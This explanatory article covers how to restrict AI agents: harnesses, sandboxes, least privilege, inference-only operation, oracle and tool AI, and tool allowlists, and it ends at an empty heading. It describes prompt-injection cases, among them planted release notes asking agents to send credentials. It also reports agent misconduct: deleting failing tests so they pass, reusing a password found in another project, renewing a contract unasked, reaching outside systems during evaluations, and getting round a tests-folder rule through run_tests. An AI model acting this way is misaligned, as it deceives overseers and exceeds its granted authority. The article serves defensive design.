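# Restricting what AI agents may do: inference-only operation, approved tools and supervised autonomy

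## What is being restricted when an AI agent's scope is restricted?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses the next action until the task ends. People use agents to write software, search the web, sort email and update business records. Restricting an agent's scope means limiting which of its chosen actions can take effect. These limits vary in kind and strength, mostly because of how the loop works.

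For example, a developer keeps a program in a repository, where a team stores its shared code and a record of changes. The program relies on a library, a package of code that other people wrote and maintain. When a new version of the library comes out, the developer asks a coding agent to update the library, run the program's tests and propose the change to the team for review.

### The agent loop

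*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Codex has a model and a harness, the ordinary software that passes text to the model and carries out what the model requests. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with the format for requesting each one, a note of the current folder, and the developer's request. The model reads the prompt as a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and generates new tokens, which software converts back into text. This output is either a final message to the developer or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something.

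For the library update, the first tool call would probably be a request to print the file that lists the project's libraries. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. Later calls might edit a version number, download the new version, and then start the tests. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the developer instead of making another call.

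The model itself never touches a file during this sequence. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of each tool and, later, the result of using it, but never the tool's code. The developer's own application executes most tools. Anthropic's servers execute a few, such as web search, and with these the model may search, read and search again before the application receives anything. Who runs the code matters for control because that party is the one who can decline to run it.

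A restriction can sit in the harness, the operating system or the network. The harness can refuse a tool call. The operating system can confine the programs that the harness starts to certain files and networks, in an environment called a sandbox. A network filter can refuse connections to all but a few outside addresses, which is called egress control. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that the system should check authority at each tool call, whereas the common practice is to give the agent a broad credential at the start and trust it from then on. Their definition of a tool call includes harmless-looking reads as well as writes, since reading private data also exercises somebody's authority.

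Where a restriction is enforced affects what it covers. The harness can check a request and its arguments, but it has little control over a program once it has started it. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* course slides give the example of SSH keys, the files that let a developer log in to other machines. A harness rule can stop the agent's file-reading tool from opening these files, but an ordinary shell command can still open them. An operating-system sandbox can block that too, because it restricts the shell command and everything the command starts. However, a sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the one in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools that a user connects from other servers must enforce their own limits.

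### Enforced limits and other influences

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Inference means using those weights, without changing them, to turn a prompt into output. Everything in the loop above is inference. If the tests fail, the error message goes into the prompt, but the model learns nothing lasting from the failure because its weights stay the same.

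Training still has a large effect on agents, because it shapes which calls a model tends to write. Anthropic optimised its model, Claude, on thousands of successful runs that used the exact forms of certain common tools, and reports that Claude calls those tools more reliably than custom equivalents. Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as people want, makes harmful calls less likely in the same way, as does a written instruction such as "do not change the main branch". Training and instructions change how likely the model is to make a request, but the software that receives the request determines what happens to it.

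In its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic makes the same distinction between permission rules, which the program enforces, and instructions in the prompt, which only shape what the model attempts. Instructions on their own have a poor record. The two are easy to confuse because a product often contains both. Codex, for instance, inserts a message into each prompt describing its sandbox and listing the folders in which the agent may write. Removing that message would not weaken the sandbox, though the agent would presumably attempt blocked actions more often. If the sandbox were removed and the message kept, the restrictions would depend entirely on the model's readiness to comply.

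Monitoring is different again. A log of an agent's actions helps people find out what happened and step in before more harm is done, but the logged action has already taken effect. In an account of how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI (2026) treats telemetry, the records that explain an agent's behaviour, as separate from access limits and human approval. Claude Code's auto mode is an intermediate case in which, as Anthropic describes it, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. A check that can stop an action beforehand is an enforced limit, even if it is only as reliable as the reviewing model's judgement.

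### Where the harm comes from

In an engineering post on that reviewing model, Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do damage: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has hijacked it with planted instructions, or it is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. For designing restrictions, these can be reduced to three sources of harm, because overeager and misaligned agents both use means that nobody authorised.

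When an agent makes an honest mistake, it has usually misjudged how far an action reaches. It treats a shared resource as if it existed only for testing, or a colleague's branch (a separate line of changes in the repository) as its own. For example, if a program's tests begin by emptying a database, an agent that runs them against the whole team's database does a great deal of damage while following a sensible plan.

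In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the agent may obey them as if they came from its user. The agent's loop makes this possible because it puts tool results into the same prompt as the developer's request. For example, the release notes of the new library version might contain an instruction for AI agents to send any credentials they can find to an outside address. Codex labels the messages in its prompt with roles to signal how much weight each should carry, but the model has to apply that signal itself, and attackers try to make it fail to do so.

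In the remaining case, the agent causes harm without an attacker or a misunderstanding. Some tests might fail after the update, and the agent might delete them so that the test suite passes. Or the download might require a password, and the agent might use one it found in another project. A more alarming possibility is a model with a goal of its own, which Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see in practice. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have since got into real outside systems during evaluations, so that assurance is now less convincing.

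Anthropic's answer in all of these cases is to block the action. A major advantage of an enforced limit is that it can stop an agent from sending a password to a stranger without anyone having to work out why the agent tried. But because the limit ignores motive, when a harmful action and a legitimate one are the same call with the same arguments, it must permit both or refuse both.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

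Under the principle of least privilege, a program, like a user, should have only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, and it has been standard in computer security since. The library update requires few permissions, but if the developer starts the agent with no sandbox and no separate credentials, it inherits the far broader permissions of the developer's account.

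| | What the update needs | What the developer's account may add |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read and edit this repository | Other projects, personal documents, SSH keys, saved passwords |
| Commands | The package installer, the tests, version control | Any program the developer can run, including ones that delete files |
| Network | The registry that distributes the library, and the site that hosts the repository | Any address on the internet, and the company's internal systems |
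| Repository rights | Upload one new branch and open a proposal for review | Change the main branch, approve and merge proposals, delete branches |
| Other services | None | Email, chat, cloud accounts, live databases |

The items in the right-hand column don't help with the task and only increase the harm a mistake or an attacker could do. Even a correct list in the middle column leaves some risk, because running the tests means running whatever code the new library version contains. The list is also hard to get right in advance. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs with network access off by default, and UT Austin warns students that installations will fail until they turn it on. The library update would therefore stall at the download with the default settings. This is a false denial, a refusal of something the task legitimately needed, and people usually respond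 by loosening the restriction, often by more than the task requires.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies the principle of least privilege to the tools that a model can see. An agent that only summarises an email doesn't need tools to send, forward or delete one. If those tools are available while the agent reads a message from an attacker, the defence depends entirely on the model refusing to misuse them. Iyer and Babu's method withholds a dangerous tool until the task requires it and trusted evidence shows that the user has authorised it. They acknowledge that this does not prevent an agent from misusing a tool after legitimate authorisation or calling a permitted tool with the wrong arguments. Least privilege in general reduces the harms an agent can cause, but it leaves those that are possible with the access its task requires.

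*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the best-known account of what goes wrong with excess authority. It describes an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use. To let it write them, the staff had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

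Hardy asks who was to blame and finds no good candidate. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct when programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for another purpose. Having the compiler check for the name of the billing file would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and might hold more later. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from both the user and the company, with no way to state which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

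Iyer and Babu call language-model agents confused deputies "by construction", and Surapani and colleagues analyse prompt injection as a variant of Hardy's problem in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. The comparison is apt, and if anything it understates the problem for agents. In Hardy's compiler, the name of the statistics file was built into the program and the other name came from the user, so a programmer could have told them apart. A language model receives the developer's request and the attacker's sentence as one run of tokens, so something outside the model has to keep the two sources of authority separate.

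### Three kinds of restriction

The most basic restriction is on whether the system may act at all. In inference-only operation, the harness executes no tool calls, or there is no harness, so the model only takes in text and returns text, and a person does everything else. For the library update, the model could still suggest the new version number and rewrite any code that the new version breaks, but the developer would have to paste in the changes and run the tests.

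A system that is allowed to act can still be restricted in what it may reach, through lists of approved tools, sandboxes and limits on outside addresses. For Codex, OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a read-only profile, a profile that permits writing inside the project and in temporary folders, and one that removes the local sandbox restrictions. Under a read-only profile, the agent could inspect the repository and report which parts of the code the new library will break, but could not fix them.

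The last kind of restriction concerns who must agree before an action goes ahead. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops for the user's approval before most edits, commands and network connections; in auto mode, the second model mostly decides instead of the user. The idea of such a pause is old. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before access, so that a person can judge whether the access is needed.

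Reach and agreement are easy to confuse because products often set both in one place. A Claude Code rule can allow a command, deny it, or have the program ask first. Codex has one setting for what the agent can touch and another for when it must ask, which is useful because the two can vary independently. The developer could let the agent work uninterrupted in a sandbox that contains only the repository and can connect only to the library registry, and require approval only for uploading the finished branch. Alternatively, the developer could give the agent access to the whole machine and approve every command by hand. A careless approval in the sandbox can expose only the repository, whereas on the open machine, protecting the SSH keys and everything else in the right-hand column of the table depends on the developer reading each request carefully.

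## What does inference-only operation rule out, and what does it leave open?

Inference-only operation is the strictest limit on an AI system's scope, because the model may answer but may not act. The phrase doesn't seem to have an official definition from a standards body or an AI laboratory. SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *AI inference* gives "inference" its usual meaning of running a trained model, but "only" is ambiguous. Some people mean that the weights stay fixed while the model is in use. Others mean that the model has no tools, the distinction that mattered when OpenAI halted inference with tool use for its most capable models in September 2026.

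A system can have either property without the other:

| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed in use | A chatbot that only writes replies | A coding agent such as Codex |
| Weights change in use | A diagnostic program that retrains itself on new patients and reports to a doctor | A trading program that retrains itself on its own results and places orders |

As a restriction on agents, "inference-only" is useful only in its strict sense, which requires both fixed weights and no tools. Codex could be called inference-only in a looser sense because its weights are fixed, but it can still delete a folder, so a user would learn very little about the risk from that label.

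### Fixed weights in medical software

Fixed weights make a system easier to test, because the model that passed the tests is the model in use, and no user or attacker can teach it a lasting bad habit through conversation. But the model also can't adapt when the world changes. Regulators of medical software have had to write rules about both effects. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised over 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising such devices once they are on the market.

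In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined process in which it first learns, for example from new cases added to its training data, and an update then puts the changed version into use. The same medical scan could produce one result before the update and another after it. Nearly all the AI-based devices the FDA had cleared by then used locked algorithms.

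A language model with fixed weights would not quite meet the FDA's definition. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. Many chat products also save notes about a user and add them to later prompts, so their behaviour changes over time even with fixed weights.

Locked algorithms suit the way the FDA works. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so later changes generally require a new submission. But a static model gradually loses accuracy as patient populations, clinical practice and measurement conditions change, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on planned changes to EU law. The paper adds that manufacturers often choose static models anyway,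 because of the paperwork and expense of having changes approved. The decline is also hard to notice. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it because nobody has to report a slow loss of accuracy.

The FDA's remedy is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress gave a legal basis in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out its three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make any change that follows it without applying again. The agency issued a new edition of the guidance in August 2025.

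One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant fall in the false alarm rate, while sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the monitor detects, must stay within a set margin of the original. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it. If the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, a manufacturer makes a change that its plan lists, but must apply again because it tested the change against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

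The plans work in practice for at least some devices. The maker of Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, used one to update its locked model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%, had a plan. Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers did not use plans from 2023 to 2025, which they considered a "missed opportunity", as RAPS reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. One likely reason is that a plan can cover only the changes that a manufacturer foresees when it applies.

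Language models with fixed weights go out of date in much the same way. If the library in the coding example released a new version last week, a model that finished training last year has no information about it. Developers of chat products usually solve this by giving the model a search tool. This keeps the weights fixed, but the system is no longer inference-only because it uses a tool.

### Why a tool call without a harness does nothing

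A tool call is only text until a harness recognises its format and runs the matching code. If a model without a harness writes a correctly formatted request to delete a folder, the text appears on the user's screen and the folder is not deleted. The model might then invent a result and continue as if the deletion had happened, which would be confusing but would change nothing outside the conversation.

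This protection requires a developer to turn off every tool, including any that run on the provider's servers, such as Anthropic's web search.

Removing tools prevents a lot of harm because the model can't open files, send messages or spend money, and it sees only what someone has put into the prompt. Prompt injection becomes much less dangerous. If a developer pastes in release notes that contain an attacker's instruction to send out passwords, the model can't send them. It could still obey the attacker by giving the developer bad advice, which the developer might follow.

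### How answers take effect anyway

Regulators of medical software assume that people will act on its output. The FDA's 2019 paper uses four risk levels from an international forum of regulators, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the decision relies on the software. A program that only informs the management of a minor condition is at the lowest level, while one that diagnoses or treats a critical condition is at the highest, even if it only produces information.

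The risk also depends on who reads the output. Another of the FDA's examples is a program that analyses pictures of skin lesions for primary care doctors. The manufacturer would need to make a new submission to offer a version to patients, because their using the analysis by themselves would introduce risks that nobody had considered. Similarly, the same chatbot advice carries different risks for a beginner than for a professional developer.

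People also check less as they come to trust a system. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares users of systems that only give information to drivers who follow GPS directions and lose the ability to correct them. A developer who pastes every suggested command into a terminal without reading it is executing the model's output as a harness would, but more slowly.

An answer can also change what its reader wants to do. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions an OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. A model that can persuade people to act for it doesn't need tools of its own. This risk is probably the hardest to remove, because a system that couldn't influence its readers would be useless to them.

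Finally, an agent may act on a model's answer long after the model gave it. Someone may save the answer in a company's internal documentation, where an agent with a full set of tools finds it months later and reads it as part of a prompt. A mistake in the answer, or an instruction that an attacker slipped into it, then reaches a system that can act. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that language models that only answer questions could produce plans that later, more dangerous agents would use. The post suggests, as one possible conclusion, that researchers should speed up work on agents so that the agents arrive before too many plans accumulate. That seems a bad idea, because it would certainly bring the main danger sooner in order to reduce a speculative addition to it.

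### When a program acts on the output

Suppose the developer is using a model without tools to update the library and gets tired of copying and pasting. The developer writes a short script that saves the model's code straight into the repository. The model still has no tools, but its output now changes files before anyone has read it. Next, the developer has the script run the tests, so the computer is executing code that the model wrote. The developer then changes the script to send any error message back to the model and repeat the process until the tests pass.

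By this point the developer has built an agent, even though the model's weights are still fixed and the provider's settings still list no tools. Much of the safety was lost earlier, when the script began acting on answers that no person had read. Whether a system is inference-only therefore depends on everything connected to the model, so a provider who can see only the model can't guarantee it.

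One can check what a system's answers can do by following each answer to whatever receives it first and, if that is a program, checking what the program can do. Three of the FDA's hypothetical devices differ in how much happens without a person. One recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. Another examines X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves urgent ones up the radiologist's queue, which affects patients without any person's decision but leaves the reading to the radiologist. A third helps with ultrasound scans and adjusts the scanner's settings automatically. Even an ordinary chat window acts on text in a small way if it automatically loads images that an answer links to, because loading them contacts an outside address.

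A program that acts on a model's answers is much safer if it accepts only a few possible answers. Software that sorts incoming email might accept the words "urgent", "normal" and "spam" from a model and discard anything else. The model could still put an important message in the spam folder, but it could not get the software to forward the message to a stranger.

### Oracles and tools

The idea of making an AI safe by letting it only answer questions is older than today's language models. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), called such a system an oracle AI. They were concerned with systems far more intelligent than people, whose goals might be flawed. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the subjects they discuss include physical isolation, whether the oracle might manipulate its users, and which questions are safe to ask. They found that even this narrow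 design presents considerable challenges, and that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Gwern summarises the problems he raised there. An oracle that aims to give correct answers could get more of them right by steering its users towards easy questions or, if it found a way to influence the world through its answers, by making the world simpler and more predictable. People could also use a perfectly safe oracle for harmful purposes. Some answers are easy to check. For example, finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying them together. However, most of the questions people would want to ask an oracle, such as how to run a company or treat a disease, have answers that are hard to check.

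The first two worries depend on the oracle trying to achieve something. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that it need not be. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, and has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. On his account, an agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then carries it out, while a tool does the same calculation but displays the result along with the alternatives. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can run the system in "tool mode". Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, because its instructions don't include maximising anything in the world.

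I think the main disagreement is about what makes Google Maps safe. Karnofsky's tool is safe because it has no goals. Inference-only operation removes a model's means to act, but leaves any goals that training has produced in the weights. Language models make this a practical concern because they learn from text that people wrote while pursuing their own goals. Gwern had considered the problem mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, proved good at imitating agents though it was trained only to predict text.

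Tool mode also has problems that don't depend on hidden goals. Stuart Armstrong points out that a tool's summary of a plan may leave out a downside that people would care about, or describe the plan in the most attractive way. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of every available resource, and that the AI itself is one of the most effective. A tool that only looks for the best plan may therefore recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. Today, a developer who asks a chatbot for the quickest way to update forty libraries may well be advised to use a coding agent.

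### The competitive case against tools

Gwern's main argument is that agents will outcompete tool AIs, first of all on cost and speed. He uses Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, making everything else instantaneous multiplies the overall speed by only 1/*h*. If a person accounts for half of the time a trading program takes to make a decision, the program can become at most twice as fast, and if the person accounts for a tenth, at most ten times as fast. As models get faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining time, so the gain from removing the person grows.

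The person may eventually reduce quality as well. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves suggested by several programs. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

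Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only answer. So the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it should do better where acting does help. A medical trial that can stop or change course as results come in often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed design, and a system that chooses its own data has a similar advantage. In the library update, for example, a model with tools can run the tests and read the errors instead of guessing which parts of the program the new version will break, so it gives a better answer as well as saving the developer some work.

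How much a model loses without tools depends on the task. The loss should be small for explaining a passage of code or criticising a draft, which require little beyond the text itself. It is large when the answer depends on recent facts, long calculations or trial and error. To measure the loss fairly, an evaluator would give one model the same questions with and without tools and change nothing else. Comparing two products would mix the effect of the tools with differences between the models.

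One reply to Gwern is that tools and agents are specialised and need not compete. On this view, most of a language model's ability comes from training a very large model to predict text, and the agent is a comparatively thin layer of software and further training on top. This is a reasonable description of Codex, whose harness is ordinary software. But it doesn't do much to answer Gwern's argument about competition, because a thin layer is easy to add. Gwern's commercial prediction has held up well, as OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that make long series of tool calls. *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes this to user demand, and argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents in any case.

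The argument is weaker as advice to a particular organisation. The fact that agents can outperform tools doesn't show how harmful their mistakes would be, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. A hospital or a bank can reasonably give up some performance to avoid an accident, but it can't expect its competitors to do the same.

### Scientist AI

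In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues defend the idea of a safe question-answering system, but they would build the model differently. They argue that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or pursue goals nobody specified, such as self-preservation. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would estimate their uncertainty to avoid overconfident answers. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

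The Scientist AI proposal is more ambitious than inference-only operation. An ordinary language model without tools still has whatever tendencies its training gave it, whereas a Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals that tools would help it pursue. In that respect it is closer to Karnofsky's tool than to a boxed oracle. It would also need to avoid the problem Gwern raises, that a sufficiently capable question-answering system may have to plan and search internally, and may develop something like goals in the process. Whether a developer can train a very capable model without this happening is an open question.

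Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to help researchers, including those who work on AI safety, but they also suggest using it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The Scientist AI would then no longer be purely a question-answering system, because a program would be acting on its answers. But the program would accept only an estimate and could use it only to allow or block the action. An error would block a safe action or allow a dangerous one, which is bad but much less harmful than what an agent with a full set of tools could do.

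The guardrail would have to understand the actions of agents that may be more capable than it is. If Gwern is right that agents will be more intelligent than systems that can't act, the gap will tend to widen. But judging an action is often easier than devising one, and a guardrail can refuse whatever it doesn't understand, though this leads to more false denials. The proposal is also more realistic about competition than earlier arguments for tool AI. The guardrail is meant to protect against agents that people may build despite the risks, so the proposal doesn't depend on everybody agreeing to do without them.

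## How does an allowlist of approved tools work?

A tool allowlist is a common way to limit what an agent can reach when it is allowed to act. Somebody lists the tools the agent may use, and the harness refuses calls to anything else. The list is a weak control by itself because most useful tools can also do harm: an agent that may send email can send it to the wrong person. Surapani and colleagues therefore apply least privilege at five levels: the tools the model can see, the step it is taking, the arguments of its call, the data that comes back, and the authority it passes to other agents.

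### One tool call, five checks

Suppose the library in the coding example is datekit, and the agent finds that version 3.0 is out. The model writes a tool call for the harness to install it.

The harness first limits which tools the model sees by choosing which descriptions to put in the prompt. If the prompt doesn't describe an email tool, the model will rarely try to send email. It still might, for instance if a web page mentions such a tool, so the harness also has to check the tool name in every call against the allowlist. Surapani and colleagues warn that hiding some tools isn't enough, because the remaining ones are as powerful as before.

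The system then has to check whether the current step needs the tool. Installing datekit makes sense before the tests run, but not after the agent has proposed the finished change. This check is difficult because it depends on the purpose of the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract, which is what a renewal does.

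The arguments are easier to check. The package must be datekit and must come from the company's registry. Software should convert arguments to a standard form before comparing them with a rule, since one file can have several valid paths. Surapani and colleagues suggest that the rules for an email tool distinguish drafts from sent messages, and addresses the user approved from those the model inferred. Even so, an email to an approved address could contain customer data from an unrelated task.

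After the harness runs the installer, it can filter the output before returning it to the model. The agent probably needs only the result and any error messages, so the harness can cut the rest. It can also remove passwords so that the model can't leak them later.

Finally, the agent may start a sub-agent, another agent that handles part of the task. If version 3.0 renames a function, a sub-agent could search the program for the old name. It only needs to read files, so it shouldn't inherit the right to upload code. Surapani and colleagues describe a failure in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

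### A policy for the library update

A short policy for the whole task might look like this:

```
TASK     update datekit to version 3.0 and propose the change
ENDS     when the agent opens the proposal, or after two hours

ALLOW    read_file      if the path is inside the repository
ALLOW    edit_file      if the path is inside the repository
                        and outside the tests folder
ALLOW    install        if the package is datekit 3.0
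                        and the source is the company registry
ALLOW    run_tests
ALLOW    upload_branch  if the branch is "update-datekit"
ALLOW    open_proposal  if the branch is "update-datekit"

RETURN   at most 200 lines per call, without passwords or keys
SUB-AGENTS may use read_file only
REFUSE   everything else, and tell the agent which rule applied
```

The "ENDS" line is a crude check on steps, as it only stops the agent from acting after the task is over. The other lines cover the remaining levels. Three calls show how the policy works:

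| Call | Why the agent makes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Install datekit 3.0 from the company registry | The task requires it | Permitted |
| Edit a file in the tests folder to delete a failing test | The agent wants the tests to pass | Refused |
| Edit the same file to replace an old function name | Version 3.0 renamed the function | Refused by mistake |

The developer protected the tests folder so that the agent couldn't hide a fault by removing the test that revealed it. But updating a function name in a test is a routine part of the job. Both edits use the same tool on the same file, so the policy can't allow one and block the other. A finer rule could permit changes and forbid deletions, but the agent could then change the test so that it checked nothing. The agent should probably stop and show the developer the edit.

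Refusals like this one are a drawback of the policy, and Surapani and colleagues argue that anyone evaluating such a system should count them along with the attacks it prevents. Permitted calls can also have effects beyond those their arguments specify. Installing one package often installs its dependencies, so a careful developer would extend the install rule to cover those too.

### Allowlists and denylists

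Unlike an allowlist, a denylist permits every action the developer hasn't forbidden. The developer might forbid editing tests, deleting branches and sending email. A denylist would take less time to write and cause fewer false denials, but the developer would have to think of every harmful action in advance, including different ways of doing the same thing. Forbidding one tool that deletes files doesn't help much if another tool can overwrite them.

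Gaps in an allowlist are also easier to notice than gaps in a denylist. If an allowlist lacks something the agent needs, the task stops and somebody notices, whereas a gap in a denylist has no visible effect until the agent does something dangerous. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion for this reason. The argument is stronger for agents because new tools appear so quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. When a supplier adds a tool to a service that an agent already uses, an allowlist blocks it by default, while a denylist lets it through.

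Denylists are still useful for actions that no task should include. For example, a company might forbid sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval, even if an allowlist permits it.

### Fixed lists and lists for each task

A fixed allowlist applies to every task an agent does, so security staff can review and test it once, and users learn what to expect. But the list has to include every tool that any of those tasks requires. An agent that updates libraries on Monday and emails customers on Friday can therefore also email customers on Monday, when it is reading release notes written by strangers, which could contain malicious instructions.

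A separate list for each task, like the datekit policy, avoids this problem. Surapani and colleagues call such a list an "authorization envelope", which sets out the permitted operations, the objects and recipients they may involve, the time allowed, and how far the agent may delegate. The agent can start with a credential that only proves which program it is, and receive authority to act once the system has checked a particular call.

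The hard part is producing the list. Someone who asks an agent to "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, which software can't enforce until somebody translates it into permissions. The permissions that online services already offer are usually too coarse, since a right to read files isn't limited to the files the task concerns. Some research systems derive a list from the user's request automatically, but requests are ambiguous, and an attacker who influences the request may get a broader list than the user intended. A reasonable compromise is a fixed list that people review carefully, with a narrower list drawn from it for each task.

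### Who writes the list, and what happens when things change

The organisation that deploys an agent normally chooses its tools and sets the policy, while the user decides which task to delegate. A user may ask for something the organisation prohibits, and the organisation may offer a tool that a particular user has no right to use, so the agent should have only the permissions that both can grant. It shouldn't write or extend its own allowlist, especially after reading outside text, because an attacker could use that text to ask for a missing permission.

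OpenAI advises companies to give each approved tool an owner, and to record the tool's expected effect and which agents may use it. Approving a familiar service should not mean approving everything it can do, because a single connection may let an agent search support tickets, change them and administer the ticket system, which carry very different risks.

Even a good allowlist goes out of date as tools change. An update may give a read-only connection the ability to change data, and the old approval then covers an action nobody has reviewed. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the owner has reviewed them. Surapani and colleagues propose tying each approval to a specific version of the tool and a digital fingerprint of its description, so that a change to either triggers a new review. They also point out that the supplier writes the description, which may be vague, wrong or deliberately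 misleading.

Tasks can change while an agent is working on them. Suppose the developer decides halfway through to replace datekit with a different library. The policy still permits installing datekit, which is no longer wanted, and blocks the library the task now needs. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for permissions that become stale or excessive in this way. Expiry times only partly solve the problem, because a credential may outlast its task or expire partway through.

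OpenAI advises pausing the agent and requesting a new decision, preferably a time-limited one, instead of quietly widening its access. In the example, the developer would approve a revised policy that names the new library and drops datekit. Cancelling a task may take more than stopping the agent, because its credential may still be valid at another service. Revoking the credential doesn't stop work already under way.

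### When one tool can do almost anything

A short allowlist can still be very broad. A command shell can run any program on the computer, so a list that contains only a shell permits deleting files, contacting websites and editing tests. Surapani and colleagues give `execute_command` as an example of a tool whose description puts no limit on its effects. A web browser gives similarly broad access to online services.

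Developers can limit an agent's shell access by approving particular commands. This works for simple programs, such as one that lists the files in a folder, but works badly for programs that start other programs or run code from a file, because developers can predict little about what will happen from the approved name.

The datekit policy has this weakness even though it doesn't include a shell. `run_tests` runs the program's code, which the agent is allowed to edit, so the agent could write code that alters the tests folder and then run it by starting the tests. The rule that protects the tests folder blocks only direct edits. Together, `edit_file` and `run_tests` give the agent nearly as much power as a shell.

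Removing general tools is the cleanest solution where it is practical. An agent that sorts email doesn't need a shell, but a coding agent is much less useful if it can't run code. The developer of a coding agent has to restrict what the running program can do as well as the tool call, for example with a sandbox in which the tests folder is read-only. The developer also has to limit network access, because OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted access to outside addresses can bypass the controls on other tools.

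A sandbox has the opposite weakness to a tool policy. It can reliably stop a program from deleting files, but it has no information about whether the user wanted a particular email sent. Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce a decision than a check close to the file or service. They recommend using several checks at different points.

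### Harmless tools in dangerous combinations

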